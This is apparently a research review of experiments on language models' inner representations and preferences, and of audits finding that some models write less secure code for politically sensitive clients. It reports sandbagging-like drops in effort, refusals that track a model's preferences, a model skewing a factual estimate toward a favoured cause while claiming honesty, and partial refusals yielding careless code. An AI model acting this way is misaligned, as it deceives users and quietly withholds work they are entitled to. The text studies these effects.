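In people, a second task can reveal whether the main task is represented in words or images, by using up the inner speech or imagery that the main task needs. Researchers have tried to adapt this method to language models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to remember the words TIGER, RED and JULY, to count how often "the" appears, or to multiply 34 by 26 without showing its work. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses the method to study how models understand sentences.

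The memory task is a poor match for the human one. A person has to keep the three words in mind, but a model can look back at them in the prompt, so they may take up no capacity. Counting and multiplying do require extra computation, but there is no independent evidence that either competes specifically with verbal processing, or that a different task would compete with visual processing.

A loss of accuracy may have other causes. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that formatting instructions lowered models' accuracy on MMLU exam questions by 6–10 points, and that o4-mini's accuracy on maths fell from 93% to 27%. But the 93% is for single problems without formatting instructions, and the 27% is for chains of three problems with them, so the chaining may explain much of the fall. Even a clean comparison would need two different second tasks, like the maze and the rhyming task,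 to provide evidence about the format in which a model represents what it sees.

### Withholding reasoning and disabling components

Limiting written reasoning resembles having people repeat "Monday" while they do arithmetic, since both restrict the use of words. To separate the loss of words from the loss of computation, a tester could have the model write the same amount of irrelevant text instead of its reasoning. The tester would also need a control task, such as logic problems that are equally hard and clearly verbal. If the irrelevant text lowered scores equally on the picture puzzles and the logic problems, this would suggest both depend on written reasoning. If the puzzle scores fell much less, the model would probably be solving the puzzles in some other way.

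Interfering with a model's internal components comes closer to the aim of the human method, because researchers can choose exactly what to disrupt. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) does this with a letter version of the n-back task. Like people, models get worse as *n*, the number of steps back, increases, and they often wrongly accept a letter that matches one at a nearby position. They may be attending to the wrong position, or attending to the right one while the other letters interfere with the decision.

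Gong examined attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its input. On most of the matches that the models missed, the relevant heads attended to the right letter. Focusing attention more sharply hardly helped, but suppressing the identity of the other letters raised d′ in nearly every combination of model and *n*. This is strong evidence for interference between letters. The models' accuracy alone was compatible with either interference or poorly focused attention, and Gong could distinguish them only because they implied different effects from the two changes.

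Researchers could apply the same method to the picture puzzles. They would first find the components a model uses to judge positions in real images, and confirm this by checking that disabling them makes those judgements worse. They would then give the model the puzzles in words, along with logic problems. Suppose the model normally solves 80% of each, but with these components disabled it solves 45% of the puzzles and 78% of the logic problems. This would suggest that it solves the puzzles with some of the same machinery it uses for seeing.

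The damage would have to be comparable, as in the experiments on shape and texture. Researchers could disable a second set of components whose loss lowers performance on the logic problems to 45%, and check whether the model can still solve the puzzles. If disabling either set made the model fail the puzzles, they might just be easier to disrupt. Finding no effect would also be hard to interpret, because other components may take over. Gong found that larger models spread the n-back task over more heads. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the shared representation is a picture or a list of positions, since a model could use either to judge a real image.

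## Experiments on whether a language model's preferences change the quality of its work

A tester can infer a language model's preferences from its accuracy only if those preferences affect its accuracy. Suppose a model favours one charity over another but reads equally carefully whichever one benefits. Its scores will be the same for both, and asking more questions won't reveal which one it favours.

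Researchers can test whether a model's preferences affect its work by first measuring those preferences without relying on the quality of that work. They then keep the task the same, change who benefits if the model does well, and check whether it does better work for the outcomes it prefers. Without the separate measurement, a gap in performance could have many other causes.

### Turning choices into a ranking

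The usual way to measure a model's preferences is to offer it two options at a time and ask it to pick one. With 72 options there are 2,556 pairs, and the choices will rarely all agree with a single order. Researchers therefore look for the ratings that fit the choices best. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common statistical method for this, each option has a rating, r, and the chance of picking option i over option j is:

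P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory. If two options have ratings of 2 and 1, the language model should pick the first 73% of the time. If the ratings are 2 and 0, it should pick the first 88% of the time. Many researchers convert the ratings to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of being picked and a lead of 600 points means a 97% chance.

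If a model's choices are inconsistent, a ranking fitted to them is weak evidence of its preferences. To check consistency, researchers can fit the ranking to some of the choices and test whether it predicts the rest. They can also count cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

Ratings are also only relative, since adding 100 points to every option changes none of the predicted choices. A low rating therefore doesn't show whether the model would rather have that option or nothing. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a blog post about which tasks models pick, solves this by adding an option to opt out and setting its rating to 0. A negative rating then means the model would usually rather skip the task.

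### Choosing a task and then doing it

A choice without consequences is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices and required each model to start work on whatever it picked.

In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, such as 20 instead of 10. Some tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and others were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that only preferred shorter outputs would favour the short version of both kinds of task, so Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds at the same length of output. If a model picks the short version in 80% of the tedious choices and 55% of the creative ones, its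 aversion to tedium is the difference of 25 percentage points.

Most models had such a gap, and it was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with a general capability index was 0.83. Among nine that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

The gap could also arise because a model avoids long, tedious tasks on which it expects to make errors. Each item in a list of conversions is another chance to make a mistake, while a weak metaphor isn't exactly wrong. More capable models should make fewer errors on such lists, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they may also be better at anticipating the errors they do make.

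Wang and colleagues also had models choose which of two questions to answer. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Having such an answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Several models also had a strong position bias, so the researchers added a term for position to the Bradley–Terry formula to keep that bias out of the ratings.

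These choices are more convincing than stated preferences because the model has to do the task it picks, although nobody knows whether sorting 160 words is a burden to a model. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the length of the output and acknowledge that this may be a poor measure. Their results also concern only which task a model picks, and a model may still perfectly complete a task it would not have chosen.

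### Reading questions that earn money for a cause

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their performance. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They tested five leading models from two companies on 72 entities to which a user might donate money, but did not name the models or the entities.

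They measured each model's preferences in two ways. In the first, the model saw every pair of entities once in each of five rounds, in alternating order, and picked the one with the more positive impact on the world. All entities started equal, so each was expected to win half of its 71 comparisons in a round. Its rating for the round was 1,500 plus 32 points for every win above that number, so an entity with 50 wins would get 1,500 + 32 × (50 − 35.5), or 1,964. In the second, the model ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply.

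The two rankings agreed closely in every model, with a Spearman correlation (which compares the order of two lists) of 0.91 or 0.92. To check that the models could follow the instructions, the researchers also had them put the entities in alphabetical order. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order had practically no relation to their preference rankings.

Each model then advised a user who had won $1,000 and couldn't decide between two entities. The advice closely followed the earlier ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

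This agreement shows that a model's judgements are stable across separate conversations, but not that it wants the higher-ranked entities to succeed. The preference question was which entity did more good, and someone who wants to donate sensibly is asking nearly the same thing. A model with beliefs about impact but no wish to help any of the entities would give the same consistent answers.

The reading test separates the two more clearly, because believing that an entity does good work doesn't help a model understand a passage about something else. The test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts. The user claimed to be in a competition with a $1,000 prize for answering the last question correctly, and promised to donate the money to one of the entities. The questions were the same for all 72 entities, which avoids the problem of unequal passages.

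The table gives the correlations with each model's preference ranking. In the refusal column, a positive number means more refusals for less preferred entities.

| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | Reading accuracy, 9,427 questions | Reading accuracy, 3,270 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
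| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Models B and C read more accurately when a preferred entity would benefit. Model D tended to read less accurately in that case, but the effect met the threshold the researchers had set in advance only on the smaller set of questions. Models A and E showed no clear relationship. Before the experiment, Slama and colleagues decided to count an effect in two of the five models as weak evidence of a general pattern.

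The effect was small, despite the correlation of 0.64. Model C's accuracy ranged from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. If accuracy rose by less than a hundredth of a point with each step up the ranking, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the top and bottom entities would still be only 0.6 points apart. Slama and colleagues have also published the work in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In their revised abstract, they say the differences were under one percentage point and that they didn't directly measure sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

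Some feature of the names could also have caused the differences. A long or controversial name might slightly lower a model's accuracy, and the model might also rank controversial entities low. A tester could check this by reversing the condition, so that the entity gets the money only if the answer is wrong. If the model's preferences affect its accuracy, it should now be less accurate for the entities it prefers. If the name itself lowers accuracy, it should do so under both conditions.

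A bias towards answering "true" or "false" that varied with the entity could also produce a small difference. A tester could check for this by calculating d′ and c separately for each entity.

### Refusals

In an early version of the experiment, the models refused so often that Slama and colleagues couldn't interpret the accuracy figures, and the refusals seemed to depend on the models' preferences. The researchers therefore made the models begin their replies by agreeing to help, repeated each request up to 100 times until they got a usable answer, and measured accuracy on those answers.

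They studied the refusals separately, without the forced opening. When asked for donation advice, all five models refused more often for entities they ranked low. In the reading task, Models A and B never refused. Model C refused more often for less preferred entities (correlation 0.69), while Model D refused more often for preferred ones (−0.54). Model E showed no clear pattern.

The reasons Model C gave for refusing also varied with its preferences. When the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, it was more likely to object to helping the user cheat or to supporting that entity. But the competition was the same each time, so the objection to cheating can't fully explain why it refused more often for some entities than for others.

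A tester who scored refusals as wrong answers would therefore find a larger gap for Model C, and might conclude that it read less carefully for entities it disliked. Most of that gap would come from refusals. They may still be evidence of a preference, but one that affects the model's willingness to answer, which the tester could measure more easily by counting refusals.

### How many answers a test needs

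Small differences in accuracy are expensive to detect. If the answers in the two conditions are independent, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With an accuracy of 85% and a difference of one point, n is 7.84 × 0.255 / 0.0001, or about 20,000 answers per condition. For Model C's difference of 0.6 points at 89% accuracy, n is about 43,000.

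Using the same questions in both conditions can greatly reduce this number, because a question that is too hard in one condition is usually too hard in the other. Only the questions on which the results differ then matter. If s is the share of such questions, the number of questions needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s / d²

Suppose a model gets 3% of the questions right only when the preferred charity benefits and 2% right only when the other one does. The difference is still one point, but s is 0.05, so about 3,900 questions are enough. Slama and colleagues could detect very small effects because they reused every question for all 72 entities, so a single pass through the larger set produced almost 680,000 answers per model.

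A tester who uses different passages for each charity can't take this shortcut. With 500 questions about each charity and an accuracy of 85%, the tester would need a gap of about 6 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If preferences change accuracy by less than a point, as in Slama and colleagues' data, the tester would nearly always miss the effect, and any significant gap would more likely come from differences between the passages.

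The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from Slama and colleagues' results on longer tasks. They gave the models 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Each model worked for its five most preferred and five least preferred entities, which would again receive money if it succeeded. None of the models did significantly better for either group.

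Each model attempted the GAIA tasks about 1,300 times for each group and the Cybench tasks 400 times. If a model succeeded 80% of the time and the attempts were independent, the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 4 percentage points or more on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. Repeating the same tasks makes somewhat smaller differences detectable, but probably not an effect as small as Model C's. The effect of preferences on these tasks also did not differ significantly from their effect on BoolQ. The results rule out large effects on longer tasks, but they are not evidence that the small effect on reading is absent from longer tasks.

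### Writing for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for an effect on writing because an essay can be slightly better or worse. Small effects are easier to miss when an answer can only be right or wrong.

The researchers first measured seven models' stated preferences between outcomes of four kinds. Three kinds were about saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries, or animals of different species, and the fourth was about political policies. The fitted ratings correctly predicted 94% of the held-out choices, so the preferences were consistent.

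The models then wrote persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models picked the better piece or declared a tie. They saw each pair in both orders and weren't given any information about the outcomes.

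The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties, so even the top of this interval represents a small effect. About 46 of every 100 pairs had a winner. At a win rate of 53.6%, the preferred outcome would produce the better piece in about 25 of those 46 and the worse piece in about 21.

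Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. That is weaker evidence, because each combination had, on average, only about 140 comparisons with a winner. After the correction for testing 28 combinations, a model would have had to win about 63% of those comparisons for the advantage to be significant. The tests could easily have missed a moderate effect in one model.

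### What the positive controls add

A null result, one in which a test finds no effect, can mean that the effect doesn't exist or that the test couldn't have detected it. The judges might be unable to distinguish good writing from slightly worse writing. The models might always write equally well, whatever the prompt. Or they might ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman included positive controls to check for these problems:

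| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make a maximum effort against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

When the prompt ended by urging the model to try as hard as it could, judges preferred the result in three-quarters of the comparisons that had a winner. The models could therefore improve their work, and the judges could detect the improvement. The urged versions also differed measurably. For example, they were longer and had a larger share of rare words. Work done for outcomes the model preferred didn't reliably differ from other work on any of these measures.

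The harmful outcomes test whether the models took any notice of the sponsor, which urging can't do because it is a direct instruction. In this condition, winning would fund something that developers have probably trained models to oppose, such as weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. After the researchers removed outright refusals, the remaining work was still worse than work with no outcome attached, so the models can't have ignored the sponsor's plans. The effect was clearest for grant summaries, where the harmful version won only 29.9% of the time.

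*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same experiment, gives more reasons to take the null result seriously. One reader had suggested that the models probably recognised the competition as fake. The reply was that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion that the competition was fake. The result was also the same whether or not the models could reason before writing.

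Even so, the controls don't rule out every effect of preferences. In three of the four sets of outcomes, the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving one person when a higher-ranked outcome saved a thousand. The ratings had no zero point, so an outcome in the bottom third could be something the model mildly favoured. Most of the experiment therefore compared larger benefits with smaller ones. Only the harmful outcomes were chosen because models should object to them.

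The political policies are an exception, since the low-ranked ones included a total ban on abortion and an expansion of the death penalty. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap between the two ratings, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to the blog post, this result came entirely from the policies, apparently because the models did worse work for the ones they ranked low. Nobody predicted this, so it may be chance. But it fits the result for harmful outcomes. Both suggest that disliking an outcome can lower the quality of a model's work, even though liking one doesn't raise it.

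Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by pairwise choices don't act as incentives. They have good evidence that models don't try harder for outcomes they find attractive, but weaker evidence about outcomes models dislike. They also didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost.

### Why accuracy is a difficult place to look

Zhou and Ackerman originally planned to use ordinary benchmarks. But telling models to make their best effort didn't improve scores on GPQA (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) or LiveCodeBench (programming), apparently because the models were already doing as well as they could. In a later check on LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% for none.

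These numbers are weak evidence about preferences. If even a direct instruction can't raise a score, a preferred outcome is unlikely to do so. The score could still fall when the model dislikes the outcome, so a tester using accuracy should look for a drop. A positive control would attach harmful outcomes to the same questions. If accuracy fell, that would show the test can detect reluctance, and a null result with ordinary preferences would then be some evidence that those preferences don't affect accuracy.

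Slama and colleagues' reading test had no such control. In one version, the user needed the prize to support a family, but there was no independent evidence that this should change accuracy. The results for Models B and C show that the test could detect differences of less than a point. For Models A and E, we can't tell whether their preferences had no effect or whether nothing in the prompt would have changed how carefully they read.

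Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do their best for every user, which would hide their preferences in tasks with a correct answer. They also suggest that the preferences are only associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to change much else. If the first explanation is right, preferences should have more influence where being helpful doesn't determine what the model should do.

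### Estimates and random choices

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks of this kind. In one, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet under which they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swaps the two causes.

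The bet doesn't change any facts about giraffes, so a model should give the same estimate in both versions. Most models gave different estimates, usually on the side that would send money to the good cause. In one example, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million, then revised its assumptions several times until it reached 36 million, while repeating that it was giving an honest estimate. The researchers inferred the preference from the bias, so this test doesn't show whether a preference measured beforehand would have predicted the bias.

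Another of their tests did measure preferences first. Models rated how much they liked 100 weekend activities, then were asked to pick at random between pairs of them for a group of friends. Without tools, the correlation between a model's ratings and how often it picked each activity ranged from 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.82 for GPT-5.5. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlations fell to around zero. Some of the picks may have reflected concern for the friends rather than the model's own taste. For Claude Opus 4.8, ratings of what would be good for the user explained the picks better than its stated liking did.

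### Persistence with a failing tool

In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort more directly. They told a model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient with a payment tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times it tried before giving up. They ran this 50 times for each recipient and excluded refusals. Separately, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like the recipient to get a $10 donation.

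All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The correlation between stated liking for a recipient and the average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

How many times a model retries a broken tool may reveal a preference that its accuracy does not, because there is no correct number of attempts. A model can reasonably stop after three attempts or thirty, whereas a question about a passage has one right answer, and training has rewarded the model for answering correctly. The number of attempts also has no natural ceiling, so a model can always try harder for a recipient it likes.

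A long series of decisions also magnifies the effect of a slight inclination. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of trying again after each error. It will make 10 attempts on average, which is 1 divided by the 10% chance of stopping. If the chance of trying again rises to 95% for a recipient it prefers, the average doubles to 20. That difference would be easy to see in 50 runs per recipient. If each run had only one decision, a tester would need about 430 runs per recipient to reliably detect the difference between 90% and 95%.

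But repeated decisions magnify every other influence in the same way. For example, a model may give up early because it suspects the transfer is improper. GPT-5.5 refused to send money to some political recipients in at least 47 of 50 runs, and a model that nearly refuses a transfer may give up sooner on it. Excluding refusals removes only the clearest cases of this caution. If the model also reports liking those recipients less, its stated liking would correlate with its effort even if liking had no effect on effort.

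The correlations are also imprecise, because each rests on only about 15 or 16 recipients. The 95% interval for Claude runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other two models include zero. The researchers stopped runs after 300 turns to limit the cost, which cut short one in eight of Gemini's runs, mostly in the conditions where it was most persistent. Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could choose the recipient, even though other runs assigned them the same recipients they chose. Being allowed to choose apparently increased their persistence beyond any effect of who received the money.

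A better test would separate the work from the recipient. A model could try to retrieve a record from an unreliable database, with a donation to one of two charities if it succeeds. The task would then no longer include sending money to a doubtful recipient, and the tester could use the same database and the same errors for both charities. Urging the model to keep trying would serve as a positive control. The tester would also need a version with no donation, to tell whether a model that tries 20 times for one charity and 10 for the other is working harder for the first or holding back for the second.

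## Audits of released models: when irrelevant context changes performance

In the experiments with donations and sponsors, researchers measured a model's preferences first and then looked for an effect on its work. Auditors of released models usually do the reverse. They add a detail to the prompt that shouldn't affect the task, such as where a client is based, find that the model does worse, and then propose a disposition to explain the gap.

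### Code for a client in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an audit of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity products, so it has a commercial interest in finding security flaws. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and a system prompt describing the model as a code-generating assistant. They then added phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model did every task five times in each of 121 settings, including one with nothing added, for a total of 30,250 responses. The researchers ran the model directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's own app.

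When the prompt included no extra context, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs, a minority in China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

The tasks were the same in every setting, so if the difference is too large to be chance, the added words caused it. But the Tibet prompt added both a place and a kind of system. The model may write different code for any industrial control system, perhaps because many of them run on old equipment. Checking this requires the rate for an industrial control system in no particular place, which CrowdStrike doesn't give. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad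 result, since it published a rate for only this one specific setting.

CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on other models and describes three of them: two open models from Western companies and a smaller model trained on R1's responses. According to Uren, one of the Western models wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time when the prompt contained no irrelevant context. That shows R1 was a competent programmer, but CrowdStrike does not report how much the Western models' results changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet, which would be more useful.

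A language model also did the scoring, rating each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person separately rated 85 of the responses, and the judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%. If the judge makes mistakes equally often in every setting, its 9% error rate would shrink a real gap rather than create the 8-point gap that was found. Mistakes that depend on the setting are more worrying. One of R1's programs was a website called "Uyghurs Unchained", and the name itself might affect the judge's rating of the code. Removing the names before scoring would prevent this.

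### Chance findings among 121 settings

Each setting produced 250 responses. About 48 were vulnerable with nothing added, and about 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet prompt. A standard test for comparing two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the added words made no difference.

That would be reasonable evidence if it were the only comparison, but with 121 settings there are 120 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the added words mattered, we should still expect six comparisons (120 × 0.05) to have a p-value below 0.05, with three of the six showing worse code. We should also expect about two of the 120 to show a rise at least as large as the one for Tibet.

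The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. With 250 responses per setting, the rate would have to rise from 19% to about 33% to meet this threshold, and the published Tibet result falls short. This calculation is somewhat too strict because it ignores the extra precision gained by using the same tasks in every setting. However, all 120 comparisons share one baseline, so if R1 happened to do unusually well in its 250 baseline responses, many of the other settings would look worse at once.

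CrowdStrike says that several settings differed significantly from the baseline, but doesn't say how many, or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The settings it names have a common theme, topics that are sensitive in China, but most chance findings would probably have that theme too. CrowdStrike's lists of phrases suggest that its 121 settings were 12 general contexts combined with nine places or groups (counting "none" as one of each), plus 13 named organisations. Six of the places and groups are sensitive topics in China, so 72 of the 120 settings other than the baseline would mention one.

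CrowdStrike says that the smaller model trained on R1's responses produced results that largely matched R1's and were often more extreme. This is better evidence against chance, because the same phrases would be unlikely to stand out in both models by luck, though CrowdStrike again gives no figures.

If the settings form this grid, the existing data could support a much stronger test. Tibet would appear in 12 settings, with 3,000 responses, and another 3,000 responses would mention no place or group. Comparing these two sets could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points and would separate the effect of Tibet from that of an industrial control system. Testing every place or group this way would take only eight comparisons.

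### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed independent replication. It compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. Asking the judge a yes/no question about a specific flaw in each task did not change this result. R1 also seemed no worse at ordinary programming problems when the prompt mentioned the sensitive groups.

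This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. With 100 responses per condition, a test would detect a real rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 410 responses per condition. The judge also rated about 85% of the control responses as vulnerable, which left little room for a rise. One reader who examined the code agreed that most of it was insecure. CrowdStrike found a rate of only 19%, so the tasks or the scoring must have been very different, and gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike's account omits many details of the design.

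The most useful part of the replication is a test on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of security tasks. Fixed rules score the code, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's prompt. This test also showed no noticeable difference, so the CrowdStrike finding remains unconfirmed, though an effect of a few points could still exist.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) looked for similar effects in newer models, testing four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 with a system prompt much like CrowdStrike's. When the prompt said that the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's didn't change and Claude's fell by 18%. These changes come from one task, building an administration console. Booz Allen states that it has no proof of intentional flaws and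 that the results are a snapshot from a single experiment, but it still recommends banning Chinese models from government use. It also sells AI evaluation and technology services to governments, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out.

Some of Booz Allen's other prompts change more than the user's identity. One describes an engineer at a US defence contractor whose code must meet American security standards, and another describes an engineer who must follow Chinese ones. A model that is better at applying one set of standards could write safer code for the engineer who must follow them, without favouring either country.

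In October 2026, Hirundo, another AI-security company, reported a similar gap in Qwen3-Coder. According to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news article, 70% of the applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor had vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for a Chinese client. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor*, gives the increase as 19%, which matches the relative increase from 59% to 70%.

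Both companies found an effect in the same direction, which makes it more credible for Qwen3-Coder than for R1. Their estimates of its size differ, partly because a score that adds up flaws can more than double, while a rate of 59% cannot. An audit of this kind also needs a neutral client to determine whether the American client made the code worse or the Chinese client made it better. The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters, which suggests that the model can write equally safe code for both clients. However, the change could have removed a preference, an association or something else that affected the code.

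### Rival explanations

Suppose a larger test confirmed that R1 writes worse code for some groups. Four explanations would remain, and they predict different results for different clients:

| Explanation | Local football club | Falun Gong | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to disfavour groups that China's government opposes for political reasons | No change | Worse | Little or no change |
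| Learned association between certain words and bad outcomes | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Partial refusal | No change | Worse when the model considers refusing | Worse when the model considers refusing |
| Distraction by any added text | Worse | Worse | Worse |

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write unsafe code for Tibetans, although training is the explanation with the most obvious motive. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and there is evidence that DeepSeek's training affected R1's political answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked R1 and other models 100 questions about topics sensitive in China and 100 about American politics. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models only on the Chinese topics. But training a model to give approved answers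 about Tibet is very different from training it to write unsafe code.

The same study found that the version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ from the comparison models even on the Chinese topics. Researchers could therefore test the explanation by giving both versions the coding tasks. If only the version with the unusual political answers wrote worse code for Tibet, that would link the worse code to whatever produced those answers.

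CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to give approved political answers may have taught it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things in general, so that it behaves badly when they appear. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. If so, nobody intended the insecure code, and R1 need not have any aim of harming the group.

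An association should also affect code for groups whose bad reputation has nothing to do with Chinese politics. There is a little evidence of this in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, which summarises press reports from September 2025 that CrowdStrike had found nearly twice as many flaws in code for Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. The inclusion of Islamic State fits an association better than a narrow political bias, but it also fits partial refusal, since most models are reluctant to help terrorists. As with the word tests on GPT-4, a model may have an association that never affects its work. Researchers could check for this by training copies of a model on the stories about Arlen and Boreal, the two invented charities, and having each copy write code for both.

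Partial refusal means the model neither declines a request nor fully carries it out. R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes its written reasoning noted that the group was sensitive and then planned the program in detail, but the model still gave a one-line refusal. If the same reluctance doesn't always lead to a refusal, it could sometimes produce careless or incomplete code instead. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives a possible example. Asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work and then wrote the code, with six references to software packages that don't exist. This is a single response, and the request was itself military, so it doesn't show how the model treats a harmless task for an unpopular client.

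The reasoning could supply a second marker for partial refusal. Suppose R1 writes vulnerable code in 40% of the Falun Gong responses whose reasoning mentions that the group is sensitive, and in 19% of the others, the same as its baseline. Reluctance would then be a better explanation than an association, which should also affect responses that don't mention the sensitivity. Missing security features would also suggest reluctance, since a reluctant programmer is more likely to leave things out than to add new mistakes. In the "Uyghurs Unchained" program, R1 built an administration page but didn't check who could open it.

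Across the models Booz Allen tested, however, refusal was not closely linked to worse code. MiniMax refused 80% of tasks on topics sensitive in China, yet its code became only slightly worse for the US agency. Kimi refused 32%, and its code did not change. The comparison is rough because the refusals and the code came from different prompts, but it does not support the idea that one disposition causes both.

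Refusals can raise the measured vulnerability rate even when the model's code is unchanged. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code on 10% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard tasks, for an overall rate of 20%. Now suppose it refuses 40 of the easy tasks when the client is Falun Gong. The remaining 60 responses include one vulnerable program from the easy tasks and 15 from the hard ones, a rate of 27%. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing the same tasks in both settings. The risk is serious in Booz Allen's data, where refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs with code to score.

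Distraction is the easiest explanation to test, because if it were the cause, harmless additions would do as much damage as sensitive ones. Booz Allen included a football club, a restaurant, a personal blog and a photographer's website to test this, but its main figures compare prompts that mention the federal agency with prompts that have no added context. CrowdStrike reports that the flaws in R1's code were less severe for a football fan club than for the Uyghur website. This is evidence against distraction alone, although CrowdStrike gives no rates for the fan club.

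### Accuracy and the description of the user

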